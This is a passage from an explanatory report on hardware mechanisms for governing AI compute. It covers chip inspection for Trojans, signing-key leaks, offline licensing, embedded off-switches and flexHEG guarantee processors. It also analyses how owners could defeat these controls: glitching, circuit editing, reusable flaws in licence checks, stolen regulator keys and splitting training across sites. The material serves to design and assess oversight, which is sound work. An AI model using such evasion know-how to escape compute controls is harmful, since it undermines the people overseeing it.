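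Designers can prevent this attack by not using cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues rebuilt the 28-nanometre design without the nine types of cell in the matching pairs, which increased its area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by only 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A robot firm that buys a finished FPGA cannot make this change itself and would have to ask the FPGA's maker to do it.

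The method would still miss some changes to doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, because such changes can alter a circuit without affecting its shape. More specialised microscopy can reveal some of them but costs more.

### How many chips to inspect

This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a large batch is altered, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include at least one altered chip is

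*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, a buyer needs 299 samples for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip, and if 0.01 per cent are altered, the buyer needs about 30,000 for the same chance. At 36 hours a chip, one microscope would take about 15 months to image 299 chips and more than 120 years to image 30,000.

A buyer may have to destroy nearly all of a small batch to find an altered chip. If a batch of 10,000 contains one altered chip, the buyer must sample 9,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

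Including an altered chip in the sample doesn't guarantee that the inspector will recognise it. If the inspector recognises an altered chip with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

With *f* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.5, 299 samples give only a 78 per cent chance, and the buyer needs 598 to get back to 95 per cent. Both figures assume that the inspector's mistakes are independent. If every altered chip has the same swap between two cells that look identical, the inspector will miss it however large the sample is.

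The right sample size also depends on how the attacker tampered with the supply. Factories pattern chips with stencils called masks, and a Trojan in a mask appears in every chip made with it, so examining one chip may be enough. NSA requires a full layer-by-layer examination of only one part. Larger samples are more useful against someone who mixes a few bad chips into a genuine delivery.

The people choosing which chips to test may be working for the attacker, so NSA suggests letting a machine choose, or having several parties choose and then confirm that the same chips reached the laboratory. To guard against a dishonest laboratory, the buyer can include some chips it knows to be bad and see whether the laboratory reports them.

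Imaging AI accelerators would be much harder. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre, while a large accelerator covers about 800 and has finer features. Even at the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to image a single accelerator. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues write in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that engineers have no standard platform for checking the security of these chips, and that most research has focused on GPUs.

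### From the distributor to the loaded key

After manufacture, the limiter's FPGA passes through distributors, carriers and the company that assembles the circuit board. To let buyers detect a swapped chip, NSA recommends FPGAs that each contain a private key nobody can read out. The buyer can challenge the chip, as in attestation, and check its signature against a list of public keys from the chip's maker. The list must not come from the distributor, who could add the keys of counterfeit chips.

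This test does no damage, so the firm can apply it to every chip and repeat it after each shipment. If an FPGA has no such key, the firm can temporarily load a physical unclonable function, record the value it produces, and check for the same value after delivery. Neither method would reveal a Trojan in a genuine chip or an extra piece of silicon hidden in its package, so NSA also requires X-rays of sample chips.

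A dishonest assembler could also exploit key loading by burning the digest of its own public key into the limiter's fuses. If this replaced the firm's digest, the chip would reject the genuine limiter and the firm would soon notice. But some FPGAs can store several keys, so the assembler could add its own and leave the genuine limiter working.

NSA recommends testing that the chip accepts files signed with the right key and rejects others. This test would not reveal the extra key, because the firm's testers could not sign anything with it. So the firm also needs to check every place the chip can store a key, and permanently disable the places it doesn't use.

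The NSA wants a separate team to do the checking after assembly, using files directly from the firm. The team should compare the whole flash memory with those files, because an attacker could hide a second bitstream in the unused part.

### When signing keys leak

The firm's private signing key never enters the robot, but anyone who steals it can sign a false limiter that secure boot will accept. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly disclosed a failure of this kind that had affected personal computers and servers for 12 years. Binarly's *PKfail* describes how American Megatrends, which supplies start-up firmware to computer makers, included a test key with its code. The makers were supposed to replace this key with their own, but many shipped it even though its certificate carried the words "DO NOT TRUST".

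The test key served as the Platform Key, the master key that controls which software a computer will start. Binarly found 22 untrusted Platform Keys in its collection of firmware images, affecting almost 900 products and more than 10 per cent of the images. The private half of one had leaked when someone, apparently a manufacturer's employee, posted it on a public website in an encrypted file with a four-character password. Anyone with that key and access to an affected computer could make it run malicious code at start-up.

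Other signing keys have leaked through theft and carelessness. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, list three leaks of private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking start-up firmware:

- In October 2022 a user of the website GitHub published five of them in a large collection of firmware code. That leak affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.
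- In April 2023 a ransomware group released four keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, affecting 116 devices.
- In 2025 researchers found two keys inside a firmware update for Clevo computers, and then found firmware for Gigabyte devices that relied on the same keys.

Computer makers could fix PKfail with firmware updates, because computers store the Platform Key in rewritable memory. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among that year's releases. Boot Guard keys are much harder to replace because their digest is in fuses. Devices that relied on the older leaked keys were still appearing in 2025. The robot firm would have the same difficulty if its key were stolen, because that key's digest is also in fuses.

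### Limiting the damage from a stolen key

NSA requires programmes to create and keep their keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the private key. This would have prevented a key from ending up in an update package or on a public website. The module does not stop an intruder who controls the signing computer from using it to sign a malicious file, so someone still has to check what it signs.

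The firm can also split the power to sign among several people, as Petrie and Aarne propose for guarantee processors. Suppose three people in different places each hold a separate key, and the chip accepts an update only if two of them have signed it. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.12 per cent. The firm can also lose one key and still issue updates. Splitting the keys helps much less if all three people use the same signing software, because an intruder could attack them all at once.

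NSA describes another way to split the secret key that decrypts a bitstream. The parts are stored in different places in the machine, which joins them and hashes the result to produce the key. A thief has to find every part, but the machine still holds the complete key while the key is in use.

Using different signing keys for different products limits the effect of a theft, but gives the firm more keys to protect. Matrosov and Pagani found only six Platform Keys across all of Acer's firmware and 154 across Lenovo's. A leaked Acer key would therefore tend to affect a larger share of the company's products than a leaked Lenovo key.

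Revoking a key so that chips no longer accept it works only if the firm has planned for it. The chip must trust a second key from the start and have a fuse that can cancel the first, and a copy of the current limiter must be signed with the second key. The order to cancel a key should also require a separate key, or a thief who has the first key could cancel the spare before the firm acted. Like any update, the order reaches an offline arm only when a technician brings it.

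### What open designs let others check

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan can be a separate security chip, whereas Caliptra is a block that companies can build into data-centre processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra together.

Publishing a design lets outsiders read the boot code, look for flaws or a second signing key that the code accepts, and repeat the designers' tests. It can also help attackers, as TROPIC01's public code helped Ledger's researchers attack the chip. A closed design might have hidden the chip's weakness for longer, but buyers would also have been less likely to learn of it.

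Publishing a design does not prove that a particular chip matches it. Someone has to turn the source code into a layout, and a factory has to manufacture it. The layout normally includes cells and memory blocks that the factory's customers must keep confidential, so the public has no complete reference to compare with images of the chip. OpenTitan uses the open-source Ibex core, which Dorschel and colleagues subverted by swapping two cells in the layout, a change that reading the public source code would not reveal.

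Caliptra is also limited because the chip around it is usually closed. An accelerator could contain a perfect copy of Caliptra and a hidden way to load firmware without it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of a guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. The comparison would have the same limits on sampling and imaging. They also suggest installing processors from three manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and following the majority. A Trojan in one processor could then approve a forbidden job only if another processor made the same mistake. If the robot firm required all three processors to agree, any one manufacturer could stop the arm.

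## Off-switches and guarantee processors for AI chips under physical attack

A regulator cannot rely on a remote command to shut down an AI chip, because the owner can disconnect the chip from the internet and shield it from radio signals. Off-switch designs therefore make "off" the default. The chip works only while it has a valid licence, a signed file that permits a limited amount of use, and it stops when that allowance runs out. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection.

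The owner may also want to defeat the check and can take the chip to a laboratory. One design puts the check in firmware on the accelerator's existing security hardware, another in thousands of small circuits spread through the chip, and the third in a separate processor that shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator.

### Licences in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design needs no new hardware. In its example, a regulator signs a licence for 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The licence names one chip and has its own serial number. Once the owner has delivered it, the chip's firmware does the following:

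1. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware and so has the protection of secure boot.
2. It confirms that the licence names this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, then adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It lowers the meter as the clock runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

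The record in step 3 stops the owner from using a licence twice. Fuses are a good place for it, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a new licence every week, the chip would run out of fuses in under two years, or sooner if it restarted often, because it loses any unused allowance when the power goes off. Longer licences save fuses, but they let a chip run longer after the regulator decides to stop it. A chip without spare fuses could instead send the regulator a new random number at each start and wait for a signed reply.

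The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a similar scheme in 2024. According to Ansari, the scheme cuts an accelerator to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ansari notes that it resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features under licence, so the licensing itself is familiar engineering.

Protecting a chip against its own owner is a less familiar problem. One fault in the signature check, the meter or the halting mechanism could be enough to free the chip from its restrictions, and Ansari quotes RAND's warning that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie accepts this weakness but argues that such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

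Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. Ansari, writing two years later, reports no working version on an AI accelerator. Outsiders cannot simply build one, because secure boot would reject their firmware.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is designed to remove the single point of attack. It spreads thousands of "security blocks" through the accelerator, each controlling a small piece of logic that the chip needs. One block might control a switch that sends data left or right according to the first bit of the data's address. If the block stops, the data goes to the wrong place and the chip's results are wrong.

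Each block follows the same cycle:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, so its piece of logic does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it out as a challenge. A controller on the chip collects the challenges from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs the challenge. The result is a licence for that block and that challenge only.
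4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is permanently wired into its circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block halts its piece of logic and needs another licence.

An old licence does not work because it answers an earlier challenge. The block contains no secret for an attacker to extract, and its security does not depend on trusting the owner, the controller or the network. Any of them could keep the chip switched off by interfering with the messages, but could not switch it on that way.

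### Checking the figures

The proposal bases its size estimate on a published signature-checking circuit with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that makes 36,000, which it rounds up to 40,000 for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

40,000 × 10,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent of them. The arithmetic is right, though a share of the transistors is only a rough guide to a share of the area, and the blocks also need wiring to carry challenges and licences.

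Another of the paper's calculations contains a slip. To find the chance that a new challenge repeats one the regulator has already signed, the paper assumes that a million chips each need two licences per block per day for five years, and calculates a total of 36 trillion earlier licences. Its footnote uses 1,000 blocks per chip, which gives only 3.6 trillion; a total of 36 trillion requires 10,000 blocks. The conclusion still holds, because even with 36 trillion the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 10^25 per challenge. An owner who generated a billion challenges a second for a year would have about three chances in a billion of finding a repeat.

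On the corrected figures, the regulator would also have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second, so its private key would be in constant use and harder to protect than one kept in a safe. The paper puts the data leaving each chip at about 10 kilobytes per round of challenges, which again fits 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks it would be 160 kilobytes. The operator of a data centre kept offline for security might worry about letting out even that much random-looking data, since a malicious chip could hide secrets in it.

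### Blocks without random numbers or cryptography

If the random number generator is predictable, or if someone breaks the signature method with a quantum computer, every block of the main design fails at once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore suggests mixing several designs in the same chip.

Instead of a random number, a block can use its own identity number joined to a count of the licences it has used. This combination never repeats as long as the count goes up each time. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. Burning an antifuse takes a high voltage, and several blocks might share the supply. An attacker who cut off that supply could stop the count and reuse a licence, so the block would have to confirm that the antifuse had changed before raising its allowance.

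A block can avoid public-key signatures by sharing a secret key with the regulator, who uses it to compute a tag for each challenge. However, this puts a key worth stealing in the chip. If each block has a different key, a stolen key works on only one block, but the regulator has to guard a copy of every key.

The last variant uses no cryptography. The block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits. A random challenge picks 50 positions, and the correct licence is the 50 bits stored there. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits to the owner, so 100 licences over five years reveal at most half of the secret. By the paper's estimate, an owner would then have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. Trying every combination would take 2^25, or about 34 million, attempts, which is about a year at one per second.

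That estimate is too high if the block issues a new challenge after each wrong answer. The owner has a 50% chance of knowing each bit and, if not, a 50% chance of guessing it, so the chance of getting each bit right is three-quarters. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. The paper's design adds a one-second delay to the challenge and another to the check, so success would take about six weeks on average. It would take longer with a larger secret.

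### Whether redundancy favours the defender

Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack because a single success is enough for an attacker. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* claims that its design reverses this, because an attacker must defeat every block without damaging the chip.

The claim is convincing for attacks that affect one place at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disabling a block takes one minute and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the chip. Disabling 10,000 blocks would take about a week, and only about one chip in 22,000 would survive.

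Repeating the security block across a chip gives much weaker protection against a flaw that all the blocks share. Suppose the signature circuit wrongly accepts a signature made entirely of zeros. Every chip would have 10,000 copies of the mistake, and an owner could unlock them all with a file containing that signature. Nobody could repair the circuit after manufacture. Mixing several designs helps only to the extent that their flaws differ, and designers who work from the same specification may misunderstand it in the same way.

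The blocks also share a power supply and perhaps a clock, so one disturbance could affect many of them and, as with repeated signature checks, remove most of the benefit of having so many. A complete power cut is harmless because it resets every allowance to zero. A brief disturbance could be worse if it corrupted the allowances without clearing them. If one bit of a counter represents a day's allowance, flipping the bit ten places higher from 0 to 1 would add almost three years. The paper proposes glitch detectors, duplicate counters and checks at random times. Random timing makes it harder to disturb all the signature checks together, but it protects a counter less because the counter holds its value continuously.

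An attacker may not need to defeat every block. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with some faulty processing units switched off, and an owner might likewise free four-fifths of a chip and route work around the rest. The paper recommends that several blocks control each path through the chip, so the layout of the blocks matters as well as their number.

Ansari raises a different objection, that 40,000 transistors leave little room for the protections such a block needs, judging by the space they take up in smart cards and payment terminals. The paper's own figures support this. The signature circuit uses 36,000 transistors, and storing a 128-bit challenge at roughly 20 transistors per bit would use more than half of the remaining 4,000. The allowance counter and any glitch detector would have to fit in the rest.

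But the chip could hold bigger blocks. If each were three times the size, 10,000 of them would still use only 1.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. The main design can also omit some of the protections Ansari lists, such as masking, which hides a secret from someone measuring a chip's power use. Its blocks hold only a public key, so they have no secret to hide, though they do need protection from faults. Ansari's objection therefore casts more doubt on the published block size than on the idea.

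### Editing the circuits of an advanced chip

A focused ion beam can cut and join wires inside a finished chip. An attacker might use one to permanently connect a block's "allowed" signal to "on". *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that the most common machines, which use gallium ions, are too coarse for chips made with processes below 7 nanometres, including AI accelerators.

Its evidence is one study of the machines' limits at the 14-nanometre generation. The study gives reasonable grounds to doubt that an ordinary laboratory could edit thousands of blocks on a newer chip, but it does not establish what a large state's best equipment could do. An attacker could also target the wires in a chip's upper layers, which are much wider than transistors, so a designer should avoid using them to carry any single signal that could enable many blocks.

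The paper recommends placing a block's security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a slightly misplaced cut breaks the chip. Each block could also keep several copies of its allowance, forcing the attacker to make several edits. These measures make editing slower and riskier, which matters more when attackers need ten thousand working chips than when they need only one.

### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

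The third design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), leaves the accelerator's own circuits largely unchanged. It pairs the accelerator with a guarantee processor that monitors and can block it, and seals both in an enclosure. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, came up with the concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said that nobody should be able to bypass the guarantee processor's checks, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the concept for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

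Suppose several governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. They put the rule in a firmware update and sign it, and the guarantee processor installs the update if enough of them have signed. An owner who ignores the update can keep using the chip only until the current licence expires.

To apply the rule, the guarantee processor must track how much computation went into a model that may have passed through thousands of accelerators. In the arrangement Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator goes through the guarantee processor. The processor keeps a log with a separate count for each accelerator that has contributed, and attaches the log to any data it sends. The receiving processor adds any accelerators missing from its own log and, for the others, keeps the higher count.

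Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again, and the total would be 5,000. With separate entries, the log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared to the data they normally exchange. When the total reaches the limit, the guarantee processor halts the job.

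An owner might export a partly trained model and bring it back disguised as new data to restart the operation count. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding unexplained data for three months before the accelerator can use it. Reaching 10^27 operations in ten permitted runs would then require more than two years of waiting.

A processor on the main data path could slow the accelerator down, and Ansari considers the size of the slowdown an open engineering question. Encryption is the most computationally demanding part of the work. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the traffic between GPUs would take 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all the traffic to its memory 11 per cent, although dedicated circuits could do either job. The enclosure contains the memory and would also keep out an interposer like the one in TEE.fail.

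One processor is easier to protect well than 10,000 tiny blocks, but a single exploitable bug may be enough to defeat it. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Davidad points to HACMS, a US defence research project that between 2013 and 2017 produced software with no exploitable bugs. That approach addresses only software attacks. Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify complete trust in the checks, the update system and the physical protection before such devices had been widely used, so they expect early versions to need occasional inspections.

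### What the enclosure does when someone opens it

Protection against physical attack comes in three forms, and one enclosure can combine them. A tamper-resistant enclosure is hard to get through. A tamper-responding enclosure detects an attack and acts on it, for example by erasing keys. A tamper-evident enclosure shows traces of an attack that an inspector can find later, even if the attack succeeds.

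A tamper-responding enclosure needs sensors. One method embeds a mesh of fine conductors in the walls and measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill breaks a wire. Another sends radio signals around the inside and detects changes in their pattern. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne recommend spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable them all at one place. A battery keeps the sensors working when the device has no mains power.

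The response depends on what the enclosure protects. Erasing the private key stops the device from signing reports, so an attacker cannot use it to vouch for a forbidden training run. The accelerator itself might still work, however. If the aim is to stop the owner from using it without a guarantee processor, the enclosure has to destroy it as well. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

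- Capacitors release a surge of voltage into the chip. This could suit existing accelerators.
- The enclosure burns large numbers of antifuses throughout the chip. The chip's designer would have to build them in.
- A small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, melts critical parts. This is the most experimental.

Petrie and colleagues keep the destruction mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise an intruder who took over the guarantee processors could wreck a whole data centre.

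An enclosure can also derive its secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh, as a physical unclonable function does from variations in a chip. Breaking the mesh then destroys the key, and no battery is needed. Petrie and Aarne warn that producing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. The method disables an accelerator only if the key unlocks something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. If every chip runs the same firmware, one leaked copy could undo the protection on all of them.

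AI accelerators are awkward to seal. A single NVIDIA B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Parts also break. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Letting technicians open the enclosure for repairs would allow the owner to disguise tampering as maintenance, but keeping it sealed could mean discarding an accelerator whenever a part inside needs repair.

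Enclosures have a fairly good public record on smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public reports of a break in any of them. Researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, argued in discussing flexHEG that enclosures and secure boot have limits when an adversary has unlimited time with the hardware.

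### How close the three designs are to use

| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| How permission or a rule arrives | A signed licence for one chip | A signed reply to each block's challenge | A signed firmware update, with licences to make owners install it |
| What checks it | The accelerator's existing security hardware | Thousands of separate circuits | The guarantee processor |
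| How it takes effect | The chip halts or slows down when its meter reaches zero | Each block halts its own piece of logic | The guarantee processor blocks forbidden work, and the enclosure can destroy the chip |
| Main physical weakness | One fault may be enough | A flaw or disturbance common to many blocks | A way through the enclosure |
| Public state in 2026 | Design, with similar licensing in commercial processors | Design on paper | Detailed plans and early work on parts |

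*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* reports no prototype. Work on flexHEGs has gone a little further, but neither example here is a complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, which could help identify what the accelerator is doing but could not stop it. A job advertisement by jonathan h sought engineers to design and prototype enclosures at TamperSec, which aims to protect AI chips from physical modification.

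*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends work on offline licensing in parallel. In April 2026, Ansari classed both flexHEG and embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari rates firmware licensing, which could build on attestation hardware already on sale, as closer to use but not yet strong enough to resist a state.

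Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027, which now looks unrealistic. They estimated that new accelerators with flexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Fitting the guarantee processor into a replaceable part, such as the network card, could be faster. Their plan for an outside project of $10 million to $100 million starts with a tamper-evident enclosure and leaves the self-destructing version for later.

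Some researchers propose monitoring the network around a cluster instead of altering the accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists such proposals as alternatives to enclosures and on-chip mechanisms. Monitoring can provide evidence of what a cluster did but, like a tamper-evident seal, it cannot switch anything off.

### Three tiers of attacker and the case for tamper evidence

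Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" is meaningless without saying who is doing the tampering, and sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Tier | Likely attacks | What the protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies avoiding costs or reporting rules | Weak secure boot, flaws in licence checks, disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than obeying |
| 2. Well-resourced groups outside government | Voltage glitches and measurements of power use or radio emissions, on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than obeying |
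| 3. States | Circuit editing, full reverse engineering, backdoors added during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that others can find |

The first tier probably understates what companies can do, since any data-centre owner could afford basic glitching equipment. The greater risk to a company is its own staff, because anyone who knows about the cheating could report it. For that reason, Petrie and Aarne expect only a few trusted employees to take part, but they also cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed.

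For states, Ansari proposes the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. Its inspectors use seals, cameras and records to make it likely that a country diverting material will leave evidence, not to make diversion physically impossible. An AI chip could meet this standard even if a determined laboratory could break its protections, provided the attack left evidence.

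This standard is much easier to reach. A seal needs no battery, and a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of a ruined accelerator. The protection does not have to work on every chip, because a random sample can reveal widespread tampering. Unlike the imaging that finds Trojans, checking a seal does not destroy the chip, so inspectors could check thousands. They would still need seals that work, and researchers have found ways around some used during the Cold War.

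Tamper evidence fails against an owner who does not mind being caught. A state that has decided to leave a treaty can turn the inspectors away, open every enclosure and keep the chips running. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for proving how someone has used a chip, but for promises about future use they want tampering to disable the chip. Ansari's standard suits a treaty that relies on verification. An off-switch is meant for use once the owner stops cooperating, when the regulator would learn nothing new from a broken seal.

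### Many attacks or one discovery

Ansari argues that circuit editing does not scale, because even a state could hardly afford to edit thousands of chips one by one. This is a sound argument about editing, but the owner may find something that needs no work on each chip. The total cost of unlocking *N* chips is

*C* = *F* + *cN*

where *F* is the cost of discovering the attack and *c* is the cost of applying it to one chip.

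In an example with invented figures, a laboratory attack costs $1 million to develop and $20,000 per chip, including the cost of ruined chips. A second attack uses a flaw in the licence check that costs $50 million to find, after which a program exploits it for $10 per chip.

| Chips unlocked | Laboratory work on each chip | Reusable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $21 million | $50 million |
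| 10,000 | $201 million | $50.1 million |
| 100,000 | $2 billion | $51 million |

The reusable flaw becomes cheaper than the laboratory attack at about 2,450 chips. If each unlocked chip is worth $15,000 to the owner, the laboratory attack loses money at any scale because it costs $20,000 a chip, while the flaw becomes profitable after about 3,300 chips. Doubling the cost of laboratory work to $40,000 a chip would not affect an owner who had found the flaw.

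Real attacks often fall between these extremes. Attackers had to do the search behind the Xbox One attack only once, but they still have to connect equipment to each console. The flaw in AMD's microcode check was closer to a pure discovery.

Mixing block designs can raise *F*. If an owner had to find a separate $50 million flaw in each of ten designs, the discovery cost would be $500 million and the attack would be profitable only above about 33,000 chips. This assumes that finding one flaw doesn't help find the next. Firmware has an advantage here because its maker can fix a flaw and raise the minimum version, at least on chips whose owners still need new licences.

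The regulator's private key would be the most useful secret for an attacker to steal, because the thief could then sign a valid licence for any chip without touching its hardware. The remedies are the same as for a firm's signing keys, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several signatories for each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

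## What intact hardware does not guarantee

Suppose the robot firm has done everything well. Its limiter loads only genuine and current files, withstands glitches and came through an honest supply chain, and nobody has stolen the signing key. The circuit in the chip is then the one the firm wrote. Before concluding that the arm is safe to work beside, the factory still has to assume several other things:

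1. The rule describes the danger.
2. The data the rule works from is true.
3. Nothing can move the arm without going through the limiter.
4. Stopping is safe.
5. Whoever controls the rule uses that power properly.
6. The protection lasts as long as the arm.

A licence check or usage counter in an AI accelerator relies on the same assumptions. The chip can pass every signature check and answer every attestation challenge correctly even when any one of these assumptions is false.

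### When the rule misses the danger

A limit of 250 millimetres a second keeps the arm from hitting anyone hard, but the arm could still slowly crush a hand against a wall or drop a casting on someone's foot. The firm could add limits on force and position, but only for dangers its engineers have thought of.

Rules for AI often miss harms because they measure something only loosely related to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies how states could check each other's compliance, notes that even if a state proved beyond doubt that it trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, it would still take a separate argument to show that the limit addresses the risk.

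The right threshold also changes over time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. The Act allows updates to the threshold but sets no formula for them.

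A fixed limit can also become too loose, even if the hardware counts operations accurately, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed halves every year. After three years, a limit of 10^26 operations would permit a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 operations when the limit was set.

### False readings

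So far, the limiter has checked only the speeds in the planner's commands. Suppose the firm adds a sensor on the joint so that the limiter can also stop the arm when a faulty motor drive moves it faster than commanded. Someone unplugs the sensor and connects a small circuit that always reports a speed of 200. If the drive then fails and swings the arm at 2,000, the limiter compares 200 with the limit of 250 and lets the arm continue.

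The firm could have the sensor sign its readings, which would expose the substitute. But a genuine sensor can sign a misleading number. The limiter works out the speed at the tip of the arm, *v*, from the joint's turning speed ω and the arm's reach *r*:

*v* = ω*r*

An arm with a reach of 0.5 metres, turning at 0.5 radians a second, moves its tip at 250 millimetres a second. If a technician fits a longer tool that extends the reach to 0.8 metres and forgets to update the file, the tip moves at 400 millimetres a second while the limiter still calculates 250. This happens even though the sensor is accurate, every signature is valid, and nobody has attacked anything. A radar unit could measure the tip's speed directly, and the limiter could stop the arm whenever the measured and calculated speeds differed by more than a small margin.

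A rule enforced by an AI chip may depend on what a job is for, but the person describing the job is often the one suspected of breaking the rule. Baker and colleagues consider having chips sign records of the code and data they used, but list recognizing disguised models and data as an unsolved problem. An owner might also fabricate records of a training run that never happened. Inspectors could re-run random segments of the recorded training on computers they trust and compare the results, although they would need further tests to catch records designed to pass this one.

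### Work that goes round the device

Many motor drives have a service connector that lets a technician move the arm during repairs. If that connector works during normal operation, anyone with a laptop can bypass the limiter and move the arm at any speed. The firm can route the connector through the limiter or have a key switch disconnect it.

Closing off every route around a rule on AI training is much harder, because the work can move to other chips. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations and monitors only large data centres. A site with 5,000 accelerators, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 19 months to reach the limit. Ten such sites together would need about 58 days, plus any time lost to slow connections between them. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could join a distributed run, and conclude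 that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Another proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange while training one. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code.

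Customers can also split a job among cloud providers so that no single provider sees enough to report, as Ansari points out. A rule about new chips does not cover older ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that states register their existing AI chips, but says they could probably exempt consumer graphics cards.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

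NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining is a usage rule in commercial chips with a public record from start to finish. In early 2021, people were buying up graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded computers for computing enormous numbers of hashes. NVIDIA wanted its new RTX 3060 card to go to gamers. Its *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the card's driver, the software that operates it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, NVIDIA promised a secure handshake between driver, chip and firmware, and said owners could not bypass the limit by installing an older driver.

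The limit lasted less than a month. In March, NVIDIA gave developers and testers a driver, version 470.05, that mined at full speed. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. Nobody had broken the handshake. NVIDIA said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date.

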